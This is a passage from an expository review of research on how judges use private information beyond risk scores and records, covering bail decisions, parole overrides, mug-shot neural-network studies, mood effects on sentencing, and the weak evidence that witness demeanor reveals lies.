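The high-skill judges did better than their predicted versions, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the high-skill group used private information well, while the low-skill group only added noise.

That contrast comes partly from how they formed the groups. They sorted judges by misconduct, and the two predicted versions had almost the same misconduct rates. Even if the groups differed only by luck, it was almost certain that the group with less misconduct would beat its predicted version and the other group would do worse than its own. A more convincing test would sort the judges using half of their cases and compare them with their predicted versions in the other half. The similarity between the two predicted versions is better evidence, because sorting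 doesn't guarantee it. It suggests that the judges differed in skill mainly because of something other than how they used the record.

The figures for all 62 judges don't have this problem. Their departures from their usual treatment of the record raised the misconduct rate by 1.9 points, with a standard error of 0.5. As in New York, the judges would have done better on average by sticking to their habits. But the way they weighed the record accounts for only 0.5 of the 2.4 points here, while in New York it caused about as much harm as everything else. Seeing the score may have helped these judges weigh the record more sensibly.

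### Addresses, telephones and bail money

Angelova and colleagues also coded private facts from the written reports and checked how each affected the chance of release among people with the same score and record.

| Fact in the report | Effect on release, high-skill judges | Effect on release, low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 points | −9.1 points |
| No telephone number | −6.4 points | −9.6 points |
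| Violent charge against an adult | −4.4 points | −2.0 points |
| Aggravating factor noted by the pretrial officer | −0.5 points | +2.3 points |

The researchers say that an address in another state and a missing telephone number did little to predict misconduct, while violent charges and aggravating factors did predict it. If so, low-skill judges reacted too strongly to the first two and too little to the other two. The difference for telephone numbers could be due to chance.

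These facts explain very little of the gap in performance. When the researchers added them and the other private facts they had coded to the low-skill predicted judge, the unexplained remainder fell only from 2.8 points to 2.5. An out-of-state address was unlikely to explain much, since only 3% of defendants had one. Most of what went wrong in the low-skill judges' decisions came from something the researchers had not coded.

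Money bail may partly explain the low-skill judges' worse results. They were 10 percentage points more likely to require it, although the reports contained no information about what defendants could afford. If a judge guesses wrongly about that, a safe defendant may stay in jail while a riskier one pays and leaves. But the low-skill judges' defendants also had more misconduct when they were released without having to pay, so money bail can't be the only reason.

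High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim. These conditions could reduce misconduct directly, which would lower a judge's misconduct rate even if the judge were no better at predicting who is risky. But they can't account for the whole 5-percentage-point gap in misconduct between the groups. High-skill judges used these conditions and mental health treatment more often by a combined 31 points. Even if no defendant got more than one condition, each would have to cut the chance of misconduct by about 16 points to explain the gap, and the average risk was only about 16% to begin with.

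The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges, asking how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to require bail money. High-skill judges were 16 percentage points more likely to rate private facts such as mental health, substance abuse and finances above the median in importance, and 19 points less likely to rate race and gender that high. Both differences are about two standard errors from zero, so they are only suggestive. The judges answered in 2021 and 2022, after the period covered by the court data, and some may have been reluctant to admit that race mattered to them.

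### After an unrelated violent case

The best evidence of noise comes from judges' decisions after an event that gave them almost no information about the next defendant. The event was hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Angelova and colleagues followed 51 judges through the first such case in the data and compared their decisions in the following shifts with those of judges who hadn't had such a case.

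Release rates for other defendants fell by 5.4 points (standard error 1.7) over the next four shifts and were back to normal by the fourth. Judges were reacting to someone else's crime, since the expected release rate for these defendants, based on everything in their reports, fell by only 0.3 points.

The drop in release rates was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Low-skill judges' release rates fell 5.6 points and high-skill judges' hardly changed, though the difference between the two groups of judges is just short of statistical significance.

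Misconduct among the people judges still released didn't fall noticeably, which suggests that judges chose the extra detentions badly. This is weak evidence, because the estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the extra detainees had been twice as risky as average, misconduct among those released would have fallen by only about 1 point, too little for the study to detect.

### Former police officers

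The researchers tested whether any traits identified the better judges. Experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and a past job as a prosecutor made no clear difference. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and their defendants' misconduct rates, compared with the score, were 2.5 points worse than those of other judges. The second result has a standard error of 0.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance from testing several traits. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives, but they have no direct evidence.

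A judge's override rate didn't reliably predict performance either, whereas Hoffman and colleagues found that hiring managers who made more exceptions had worse results. The estimates for judges leaned the same way, with a 10-point higher override rate associated with a misconduct rate about 2 points worse relative to the score (standard error 1.2). With only 62 judges, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

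### Parole officers who change the level of supervision

Overrides look more successful in *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole officers in Georgia. A score from 1 to 10 determines the level of supervision the state recommends after prison, and the recommendation changes between 5 and 6 and between 8 and 9. Officers can choose a stricter or more lenient level. The researchers focused on 8,352 people near these thresholds who left prison between 2013 and 2015, and treated the assignment of officers as random.

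| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose more lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

The people in these groups already differed. For example, those whom officers supervised more strictly had spent longer in prison and had fewer drug arrests. Assamidanov and Powell use the assignment of officers to account for such differences, and conclude that stricter overrides reduced rearrests and that lenient ones had no significant effect.

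This doesn't show that the officers could tell who was risky. If close supervision prevents crime, an officer who chose people for it by tossing a coin would also reduce rearrests. Evidence of skill would be that supervision reduced rearrests more among the people officers picked than it would have among others with the same score. The result for lenient overrides is just as ambiguous. Officers may have spotted people who needed less supervision, or the level of supervision may not have mattered much for anyone near those thresholds.

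McPhee, Heilbrun and Cubbon (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, studied how juvenile court judges and probation officers use risk assessments when deciding on residential placements. A placement can change a young person's behavior, so a good outcome afterwards doesn't prove that the prediction was right. Bail is easier to study because the main choice is between jail, where misconduct is impossible, and release.

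### When a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

Angelova and colleagues assume that each judge releases people in order of how risky she thinks they are, starting with the least risky. A recommendation can change that order even if it doesn't change how risky she thinks anyone is.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary of the study, Kentucky judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. From that month they also received recommendations, but only for defendants with scores below a cutoff. The judges had no new information about risk, so if their treatment of people below the cutoff changed relative to people above it, the recommendation was probably the cause.

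Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this as a change in the downsides of certain decisions for judges. One plausible downside is blame. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a violent crime, she can point to the recommendation instead of taking all the blame herself.

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have responded to recommendations too. Their release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although risk rose only gradually with the score.

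This makes it harder to tell what a judge knows from her decisions. Suppose one defendant has a release recommendation and another has a detention recommendation, but the judge correctly believes that the first has a 25% risk and the second a 20% risk. To protect herself, she follows both recommendations. A researcher who sees only her decisions would count her as agreeing with the score, even though her private information led her to rank the defendants correctly. The pressure can also stop a judge from acting on a worthless hunch, so it could hide poor private information as well as good.

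McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model decision-makers who are reluctant to go against a recommendation and therefore follow it too closely. They show that withholding an algorithm's recommendation in some cases can improve final decisions, because people can then use what they know without going against official advice.

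## What a defendant's photograph adds to a judge's decision

The New York City study had no photographs of the defendants. With a photograph of every defendant, researchers can observe part of the judge's private information by turning each face into a number. They can then test whether that number predicts the judge's decision and, separately, whether it predicts the defendant's behavior.

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) matched arrest photographs (mug shots) from the sheriff's website in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, to charges, prior convictions and bail decisions. That gave them about 51,000 usable arrests from January 2017 to January 2020. They built their models on 22,696 of these and report results for another 9,604, in which judges detained 23.3% of defendants. They left the remaining 19,009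 untouched until the journal had accepted the article, so that they couldn't keep adjusting the models until the results looked good. The main findings also held in those cases.

### Predicting the judge from a picture

The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict from the photograph alone whether the judge would detain the defendant. A second model used the charge, prior record, age and sex. They then combined the two.

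If you pick one detained defendant and one released defendant, the combined model gives the detained one a higher predicted chance of detention 78% of the time. A model that uses only the photograph does so 62.5% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time, so the photograph alone achieves 45% of the combined model's improvement over guessing. The photograph alone explains 3% of the variation in decisions and the combined model explains 11%, so by this second measure the photograph's share is 27%.

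The face's contribution beyond the record is the difference between the combined model and a model of the record alone, which neither percentage measures. A photograph shows a defendant's sex and rough age, which are also in the record, so the two models partly overlap and the difference is probably smaller than either percentage suggests.

The differences in detention rates are still large:

| Comparison | Difference in detention rate |
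|---|---|
| Quarter of faces with the highest predicted detention and quarter with the lowest | 20.4 points |
| Men and women | 10.2 points |
| Violent and nonviolent charges | 4.8 points |
| Quarter with the darkest skin and quarter with the lightest | 4.3 points |

To check whether the network's predictions only reflected known biases, Ludwig and Mullainathan paid people to rate the photographs for skin tone and for four qualities that psychologists had linked to people's reactions to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. These ratings, together with age, sex and race, explained 1.6% of the variation in judges' decisions. Adding the network's prediction raised this to 3.7%. The prediction therefore contained information about judges' decisions that the known features did not, though this comparison did not control for the charge or the criminal record.

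Most people can't see what the network detects. When participants looked at pairs of mug shots matched for sex, race and age, they guessed which defendant was more likely to be detained only 51.4% of the time. Fifteen staff members from a public defender's office and a legal aid society did much better. In a sample of 360, their guesses explained about as much of the variation in judges' decisions as the network did. But the guesses and the network together explained almost exactly the sum of what each explained alone, so the staff apparently noticed different things from those the network detects.

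### Naming the difference

A prediction made from thousands of pixels doesn't show what judges are reacting to. Comparing real photographs doesn't help much either, because any two faces differ in many ways unrelated to detention.

Ludwig and Mullainathan instead generated artificial faces. They trained one network to produce realistic mug shots and another to distinguish them from real ones, so that each improved in response to the other. They could then change an artificial face step by step to raise or lower its predicted chance of detention while keeping it realistic. Two versions of one man's face had predicted chances of 13% and 41%.

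Next, 54 participants looked at 50 such pairs each, guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of detention, and learned the right answer each time. They started out little better than chance but reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. When the researchers asked them to describe the difference, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person was.

People can see patterns where there are none, as the interviewers who heard random answers did, so the researchers tested whether "grooming" was the right name for this one. They had 343 other people rate the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Defendants with higher ratings had lower predicted chances of detention, and judges did detain them less often.

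To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on pairs of detained and released defendants who matched on grooming and skin tone. They generated new faces and asked new participants to describe them. About 22% of the comments referred to a wide or full face, a feature the researchers called "heavy-faced". Judges detained heavy-faced defendants less often.

| Feature | Change in detention rate for a one-standard-deviation increase | The same, after adjusting for the other features |
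|---|---|---|
| Heavy-faced | −2.8 points | −2.6 points |
| Well-groomed | −2.0 points | −1.0 point |

The adjustment includes age, sex, race, the psychologists' four qualities and participants' guesses about the judge's decision. It halves the result for grooming, which then falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Tidy people probably also look more competent, so the ratings overlap. The result for heavy faces hardly changes. All the named features together, including the two new ones, explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest is probably prediction error, and some may come from features that nobody has named.

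These correlations don't prove that judges react to grooming. The study counts defendants as released only if the judge let them go without bail or they paid bail within three days. Well-groomed defendants may have more money, or relatives who can pay quickly, and would then be released more often even if their appearance didn't affect the judge. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that grooming and heavy-facedness don't seem to be simply stand-ins for wealth, drug use or mental health. They also ran an experiment in which participants made imaginary bail decisions using a criminal record and a photograph that the researchers had randomly altered. Participants detained people more often when the photograph made them look less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Differences in wealth can't explain that result because the alterations were random, but the participants weren't judges.

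### Does the face predict rearrest?

Judges could be right to react to a face if it helps predict risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan write that they aren't claiming a mug shot predicts a defendant's behavior, and they compare such a claim to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the skull. But among released defendants in their data, the rearrest rate was 6.1 percentage points higher when the network's predicted chance of detention, based on the face, was 10 points higher. The difference was still 5.7 points after adjusting for demographics, the ratings and participants' guesses.

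They then asked whether this relationship was strong enough to justify the judges' decisions:

1. When the face-based prediction was 10 points higher, judges' actual detention rate was 7.0 points higher.
2. When a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest was 10 points higher, the detention rate was 6.1 points higher.
3. If judges reacted to the face only as a sign of risk, those 7.0 extra points of detention should therefore correspond to about 11.4 extra points of risk.
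4. The observed difference in rearrest was only 6.1 points.

So the risk associated with the face accounts for a little over half of the difference in detention. This looks like the earlier example of a judge who correctly sees nervousness as a bad sign but reacts too strongly to it.

The rearrest figures cover only released defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculate that the relationship between the face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among jailed defendants as among released ones to justify the judges' decisions. They consider this implausible. Their calculation leaves out the possibility that jailed defendants were riskier on average for other reasons, which could also strengthen the overall relationship, but probably not by enough. Based on the published figures, if jailed defendants were 30 percentage points more likely to be rearrested, the 6.1-point difference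 would rise to only about 8 points.

A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't hold the criminal record constant. Suppose people with long records tend to look more disheveled, and judges jail them because of their records. The face would then predict both detention and rearrest, even if judges ignored it and it added no information beyond the record. To find out whether a face helps once the record is known, researchers would have to compare rearrest among people with the same charge and record but different faces. The test also uses the network's overall prediction, so it doesn't show whether poor grooming or a thin face predicts anything by itself.

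The comparison also assumes that judges respond correctly to risk in general. If judges in Charlotte underreact to risk in the record, as judges in New York seemed to, their reaction to the face might be about right. The study measures risk only by rearrest, but judges may also consider the risk of flight. If faces predicted missed court dates, more of the judges' reaction to them would be justified.

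Rearrest is an imperfect measure for another reason, because police may be more likely to arrest people who look a certain way. If so, faces are less informative than they seem, which would strengthen the case that judges overreact to them. Ludwig and Mullainathan also argue that the face is unlikely to be a well-understood sign of risk, because experienced defense staff didn't recognize what the network had found. This is weaker evidence, since people can react to something without being able to describe it. Overall, their evidence supports only the tentative conclusion they draw, that the face's influence reflects judges' errors.

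### Untrustworthy faces and death sentences

*Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* (Wilson and Rule, 2015) compared convicted murderers in Florida who had been sentenced to death with others sentenced to life. The sample included 371 men on death row, nearly all of those there, and 371 serving life (Pacific Standard, *Another Reason to Oppose the Death Penalty*). In the study, 208 online participants each rated about 100 faces for trustworthiness (ABA Journal, *Inmates are more likely to get the death penalty*). Men whose faces were rated less trustworthy were more likely to have received a death sentence.

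Perhaps men who committed worse murders also looked less trustworthy. To test this, Wilson and Rule repeated the study with men who had been wrongly convicted and later exonerated, whose faces couldn't be evidence about a murder they hadn't committed. They found the same pattern. But Scientific American's *Convicts with Untrustworthy, Aggressive Faces more Likely to Get Death Penalty* reports a sample of only 37 men, 20 sentenced to death and 17 to life, so a few unusual cases could change the result. The men may also have differed in other ways that affected their sentences, such as their prior records.

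*Facial Trustworthiness and Criminal Sentencing* (2020), a comment on the study, describes several attempts to replicate the Florida finding, the first using the original photographs. Rating the same photographs again can show whether the result depended on the particular raters, but not whether the photographs were misleading, because the same man may look trustworthy in one picture and shifty in another.

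In Ludwig and Mullainathan's bail data, each extra point on a nine-point scale of facial trustworthiness went with a detention rate 1.9 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the other three psychological ratings. Adjusting for age, sex, race and skin tone as well reduced the difference to 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7. If judges do react to how trustworthy a defendant looks, the effect on these bail decisions was modest.

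### Sentences after a football loss

The result of a football game can't reveal anything about a defendant, though a face might. The finding mentioned earlier about Louisiana judges comes from Eren and Mocan's *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018). They studied 9,234 first-time juvenile offenders sentenced by 209 judges during Louisiana State University (LSU) football seasons from 1996 to 2012. Sentences were custody or probation and averaged 514 days.

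LSU had 14 surprise losses, meaning games it lost after bookmakers had favored it by at least four points. In the working week after such a loss, sentences were 32 days longer (standard error 13), an increase of about 6%. Neither losses in games expected to be close nor surprise wins had a clear effect. Surprise losses didn't change the chance that a defendant got custody instead of probation.

Several checks suggest that the losses affected the judges. Sentences weren't longer than usual in the week before a surprise loss, or after surprise losses by five successful teams from elsewhere. Judges with an undergraduate degree from LSU added 72 days to sentences after a surprise LSU loss, while judges from other colleges added 11. The difference between these estimates is about two standard errors, so it could still be partly due to chance. Eren and Mocan acknowledge that upset juveniles might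 behave worse in court and provoke longer sentences. Judges would then be reacting to something they observed, but it's hard to see why the juveniles' behavior would matter more to LSU graduates.

After losses, sentences rose by 43 days for Black defendants and 5 days for white defendants. The gap between these estimates is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence for a racial difference is suggestive. In other weeks, sentences showed no clear racial difference after adjusting for the offense and other factors. Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern in release rates, which fell mainly for non-white defendants after judges heard an unrelated violent case.

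The football finding shows that mood can add noise to a judge's decisions, but surprise losses explain less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in sentence length. Only 781 of the 9,234 cases followed a surprise loss, and the effect in those cases was an extra 32 days. Judges can be in a bad mood for many other reasons, and the study can't show how much those affect sentences in total.

### Movement, voice and conduct

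Ludwig and Mullainathan treat the mug shot as a reasonable substitute for what the judge sees, because officers take it shortly before the hearing. But it captures only one expression, against a gray background. It can't show whether the defendant trembles, interrupts the judge, speaks calmly or turns to look at a relative in the courtroom. In Mecklenburg County, lawyers usually speak for defendants, so a defendant's voice may matter less there than in courts where judges question defendants.

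The combined model of record and face leaves 89% of the variation in decisions unexplained. Not all of that is private information, because even a model given every defendant's exact probability of detention couldn't predict each yes-or-no decision. The unexplained part also includes differences between judges, the police account of the arrest, and anything that lawyers or relatives say at the hearing. A judge's reaction to the defendant's manner would be mixed in with these.

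Researchers could measure some of that reaction from video recordings of hearings, using ratings of voice and movement in the same way as ratings of grooming.

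## Whether a witness looks truthful

Trial judges watch and listen to witnesses, sometimes for hours. Appeal judges usually have only a transcript, so a witness's manner, which lawyers call demeanor, is private information for the trial judge. Appeal courts cite this as one reason for accepting a trial judge's view of who told the truth.

### What a transcript leaves out

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985), a dispute over a job. Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants to run the city's recreation programs. The city hired Donald Kincaid, a 24-year-old who had just graduated. One issue at trial was whether the hiring committee had asked only Anderson how her spouse felt about the job. Auddie Boone, the one woman on the committee, testified that it hadn't asked the other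 applicants. She then recalled telling Kincaid that his new bride wouldn't mind.

The trial judge decided that Boone's remark to Kincaid was a joke and that the committee had discriminated against Anderson. An appeal court reversed the decision, partly because it read the same words as proof that Kincaid had faced the question too. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, reasoning that only he could have noticed the "variations in demeanor and tone of voice" that affect whether a listener believes a witness. Boone's tone might have made it obvious that she was joking, and the appeal judges couldn't hear it.

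Under this ruling, an appeal court can almost never overturn a judge's choice between two witnesses if both tell coherent, plausible stories and no outside evidence contradicts the one the judge believed. It can still overturn a finding that the judge calls a matter of credibility if documents contradict the witness or the story makes no sense. The justices also gave two reasons for deference that could hold even if demeanor were worthless as evidence. Trial judges have experience in deciding facts, and repeating their work takes a lot of court resources.

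Boone's tone mattered as evidence of what she meant, not of whether she was lying, and a sound recording would also have preserved it. American courts use demeanor to judge honesty as well. In her 2024 dissent in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP*, Justice Kagan stressed that three trial judges had seen and heard two witnesses, and that all three had disbelieved them.

Lord Justice Leggatt was much more skeptical in *SS (Sri Lanka)*, a 2018 case in the Court of Appeal of England and Wales about a long delay between an asylum hearing and the judge's decision. He called it "usually unreliable and often dangerous" to infer from demeanour whether a witness is telling the truth. A witness who hesitates may be inventing an answer or trying to get it right. He thought judges should look at what the witness said and check it against the other evidence, which they can still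 do months later. A delay would be a serious problem if the judge had to remember how the applicant looked and sounded. The court held that a delay doesn't invalidate a decision unless it has made the decision unsafe.

The Judicial College now gives judges in England similar advice, teaching them to be "very circumspect" about demeanour, according to a 2018 family court judgment reprinted on the legal blog Suesspicious Minds. Many people still find demeanour persuasive. Leggatt, by then a Supreme Court justice, later gave a lecture on the subject, and 85% of the audience of 200 thought demeanour was relevant, according to Legal Futures' news report *Leggatt*. In the lecture, Leggatt claimed no special expertise in assessing credibility and relied on psychological research instead.

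### How often people spot a lie

In most trials nobody learns for certain whether a witness lied, so psychologists run experiments in which they know who is lying. They ask people to lie or tell the truth, then ask observers which statements are lies. Usually half the statements are lies, so an observer who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of such research, covering 24,483 observers. On average, observers were right 54% of the time, recognizing 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. Results varied little from study to study, and the most extreme ones came from studies with few judgments.

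These figures show how much weight an impression deserves. Suppose the other evidence suggests a 30% chance that a witness is lying, and the judge is as good at spotting lies as the average observer. The chance rises to 34% if the witness seems dishonest to her and falls to 27% if he seems honest. As with the nervous defendant, reacting twice as strongly as she should cancels out the benefit, so a judge who raises her estimate above about 38% because the witness seems dishonest would have done better to ignore the impression. Even these small changes overstate the value of demeanor, because most of the observers could hear the words as well as see the speaker.

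The even mix of truths and lies in these experiments also affects observers' scores. If only one witness in ten lied, observers with the same abilities would be right about 60% of the time, but someone who believed every witness would be right 90% of the time. We can't use an observer's score in an experiment to estimate how often a judge is right in court unless we know how often witnesses lie there. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines the effects of using equal numbers of truths and lies.

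Observers do badly partly because lying changes people's behavior little. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 158 possible signs of lying across 120 studies. Nearly 75% of the signs had no relationship with lying, and most of the others had a weak one, according to the summary in *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026). A witness's words are somewhat more useful, because liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often.

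Observers could also be looking for the wrong signs. In *Why do lie-catchers fail*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) used the lens model to compare these two explanations and concluded that weak signs were the main problem. In the notation used earlier, G is high because observers react to much the same behavior that distinguishes liars, but Re is low because even the best weighting of that behavior predicts lying poorly. Teaching people to look for better signs can't help much if there are few good ones.

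### Taking away the picture

Researchers can test what seeing and hearing a witness adds by giving some observers a video with sound, others only the sound and others only a transcript. If seeing the witness helps, observers with the video should be more accurate than those with only the sound. Comparing the sound and transcript groups shows what the voice adds. This design resembles the experiments that withheld an interview, except that every observer gets the same words.

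Bond and DePaulo compared results across studies that used different formats:

| What observers had | Correct judgments | Statements judged truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Picture and sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

Observers who could see but not hear the speaker did hardly better than guessing. Seeing the speaker as well as hearing them appears to raise accuracy by one percentage point, but the studies also differed in other ways. After adjusting for some of these differences, the gap shrinks to about a quarter of a point.

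Fifty of the studies compared formats within the same study, which is a fairer test. Observers who had only a picture did worse than those who had sound, both picture and sound, or a transcript, and these last three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. So neither the face nor the voice added much to the words, though only ten comparisons were between a transcript and a silent picture.

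This evidence suggests that seeing the speaker is nearly useless on average, but not that it makes people less accurate. It might do so in a trial, where a judge also has documents and other witnesses. In the interview experiments, students who met someone made less use of that person's past grades. If a witness's confident manner made a judge pay less attention to bank records, it could reduce her accuracy, even though it did no harm in a laboratory without such records. To test this, researchers would have to give all observers good outside evidence and let only some of them see the witness.

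### Witnesses who wear veils

Courts in the United States, Britain and Canada have ruled that witnesses may not testify in a niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes visible. One reason they gave was that people need to see a face to detect a lie. Leach, Ammar and colleagues (2016), in *Less is more*, tested that claim in two experiments. They randomly assigned women to lie or tell the truth, and to wear a niqab, a hijab (which covers the hair but not the face) or no veil. Observers judged whether the women were lying. The first experiment had 232 observers in Canada, and the second had 291 in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands.

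The blog Parasearcher (2016) gives the share of correct judgments:

| What the witness wore | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Niqab | 55% | 57% |
| Hijab | 58% | 59% |
| No veil | 52% | 51% |

In both experiments, observers were more accurate when the witness wore either kind of veil. This is good evidence against the courts' assumption that observers need to see a witness's face, because if they did, covering it should have made them less accurate.

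The evidence that hiding the face helps is weaker. Leach suggested that a veil may make observers listen more closely to what the witness says, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. *Detecting lies in veiled witnesses*, which seems to describe an earlier stage of the same research, found that observers relied more on verbal cues when the witness wore a niqab. But observers did best when the witness wore a hijab, which leaves the face visible, so a hidden face can't be the whole explanation.

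Another possible explanation, raised by the Pennsylvania public broadcaster WPSU (2016), is that veiled women made less effort to seem truthful because they felt less exposed. Researchers could check this by giving observers only transcripts. If veiled women's lies were still easier to spot, the difference would come from what the women said rather than what observers saw.

The conditions also used different women. The earlier research had 60 women, about 20 for each kind of clothing, and roughly half of each group would have been lying. If the unveiled group happened to include a few very good liars, every observer who watched them would do badly, and recruiting more observers wouldn't fix that.

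Clothing can also change how credible a witness seems, whether or not she is lying. In *Unveiling the Truth*, 120 participants each watched one of four videos of a sexual assault victim testifying. Those who saw her in a niqab or hijab rated her as more credible. But a general tendency to believe veiled women wouldn't explain Leach and colleagues' results, because it would lead observers to believe more lies as well as more truths.

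### The same recordings in three formats

Bogaard and colleagues avoided the problem of different speakers by recording 14 people who each described one real and one invented bad experience, such as an accident or a crime. The recordings averaged about a minute and a half. Then 246 participants each judged eight statements, four of them true, as a video with sound, as sound only or as a transcript. The researchers had registered their plan in advance and expected the video to produce the worst results.

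| Format | Truths recognized | Lies recognized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 60.7% | 39.3% | 50.0% |
| Transcript | 58.8% | 39.5% | 49.1% |
| Picture and sound | 58.2% | 36.6% | 47.4% |

The group with the video had the lowest average, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. No group did better than guessing, so, as in the second interview experiment, there was little accuracy for the extra information to reduce. Participants had also just answered questions about verbal signs of lying, which may have led those with the video to pay more attention to the words.

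Bogaard and colleagues describe earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, observers judged confessions least accurately when they could both see and hear the speaker. In another, observers were more accurate with sound alone than with video and sound, particularly for real wrongdoing. In two others, accuracy did not differ significantly between video and transcripts. Together, the studies give little reason to think that a judge needs to see a witness to detect lies, and some reason to suspect that seeing the witness occasionally makes the judge less accurate.

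The same question arises when a court holds a hearing by video link. *Deception and lie detection in the courtroom* (Vrij and Hartwig, 2021), a review prompted by the pandemic, suggested that jurors might detect lies better if masks made them listen more carefully, provided they could hear well. According to a University of Portsmouth summary of the review, people detect lies about equally well in person and from recordings. That is some reassurance about remote hearings, but they differ from recordings because the judge can still ask questions and a poor connection can add awkward pauses that the witness didn't cause.

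### High stakes and long trials

A student who lies in an experiment risks very little, while a witness who lies in court may go to prison. Fear might make the witness's lie easier to spot. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, Bond and DePaulo found that observers were slightly better at distinguishing lies from truths when speakers were more motivated. But when they compared studies of motivated speakers with studies of other speakers, accuracy was about the same, at 53.9% and 53.4%.

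Researchers have also studied lies told by murderers and lies told during criminal interrogations. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy in judging high-stakes lies was still within a few points of 50%. Studies occasionally find accuracy of about 70%, but Bond and DePaulo attribute this mostly to chance, because those results come from tests with only a few statements.

High stakes can also make people look less honest, even when they are telling the truth. When observers could see but not hear the speaker, they judged 54% of statements truthful if the speaker had no special motive to be believed, but 47% if the speaker did. Motivation had no clear effect on how truthful people sounded. Bond and DePaulo suggest that anyone who fears disbelief starts to look like the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying. An honest witness with a lot to lose might therefore make a worse impression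 than a relaxed liar.

A better argument for relying on demeanor is that judges have more time than the observers in these experiments did. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, while a judge may watch a witness for a whole day and learn how he normally talks. In 21 comparisons, observers who had already seen the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who hadn't. Familiarity seems to help, and watching for several hours might help more than watching for a few minutes. But witnesses usually have months to prepare, and planned lies are harder to detect than spontaneous ones.

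Judges also see cross-examination, in which the opposing lawyer tries to expose a lie. Talking to the speaker doesn't seem to help by itself. In experiments, people who talked to a speaker were no better at spotting lies than people who only watched, and they were more inclined to believe what they heard. But skilled questioning can produce details that someone can check. If a witness claims to have been at a restaurant, a lawyer can ask what he ate and how he paid, then compare his answers with the bill. The transcript includes the questions and answers, so an appeal judge can use them too.

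A witness's manner may still be useful while he is on the stand, because it can suggest what to ask next. If he stiffens when someone mentions a meeting, the lawyer can ask who else was there and then call that person. Observers mistake about 39% of true statements for lies, so some of these questions may lead nowhere. But because the lawyer uses the impression only to look for evidence, a false alarm wastes a few minutes rather than causing a wrong verdict. An appeal judge who reads the transcript a year later can neither see the witness stiffen nor question him. That is a good reason for witnesses to testify live, though it doesn't justify disbelieving one because he stiffened.

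### Judges who seldom find out

Professional experience doesn't seem to help either. Bond and DePaulo's experts included police officers, judges, psychiatrists and job interviewers. In 20 comparisons where experts and other people judged the same statements, the experts were no more accurate. Across all the studies, experts were more suspicious, judging 52% of statements truthful, compared with 56% for other people.

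People improve at a task when they find out which of their answers were wrong, but judges rarely find out which witnesses they misjudged. When people in one study described how they had discovered a lie, they seldom mentioned the liar's behavior at the time, and had usually learned the truth days, weeks or months later from physical evidence or from someone else. By then, a judge has usually given her decision. If decisive evidence turns up during the trial, she learns the truth but no longer needs her impression of the witness.

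A judge can't use her verdict to check whether she read a witness correctly, because the verdict depends on whom she believed. If she disbelieves a defendant and convicts him, the conviction isn't new evidence that he lied. A successful appeal would be more informative, but appeal courts seldom overturn findings about credibility, partly because they assume the trial judge was better placed to judge it. A judge could therefore misread witnesses for twenty years, have every such finding upheld and reasonably conclude that she was good at judging credibility.

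Bail judges learn that some of the people they released didn't come back to court, but a trial judge may never find out whether the witnesses she believed, or those she didn't, were telling the truth. The Supreme Court acknowledged in Anderson's case that even a judge who has heard the witnesses can't always be confident about what happened. Researchers can't measure the accuracy of real judges directly without knowing who told the truth, which is why so much of the evidence comes from students in laboratories.

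### Asylum hearings

In an asylum case, there may be no documents or other witnesses to confirm what happened in another country, so the outcome can depend heavily on whether the judge believes the applicant. If fear of not being believed makes honest people look dishonest, the effect could be especially strong here because the stakes are so high.

In the immigration appeal where the Upper Tribunal quoted Leggatt, the first judge had written that a man "looked particularly awkward" when he tried to answer a question. The other side argued that the judge hadn't mentioned the man's demeanour in that passage, but the tribunal pointed to this remark. Someone might look awkward because he is inventing an answer, because he doesn't understand the question, or because he is ashamed of the true answer.

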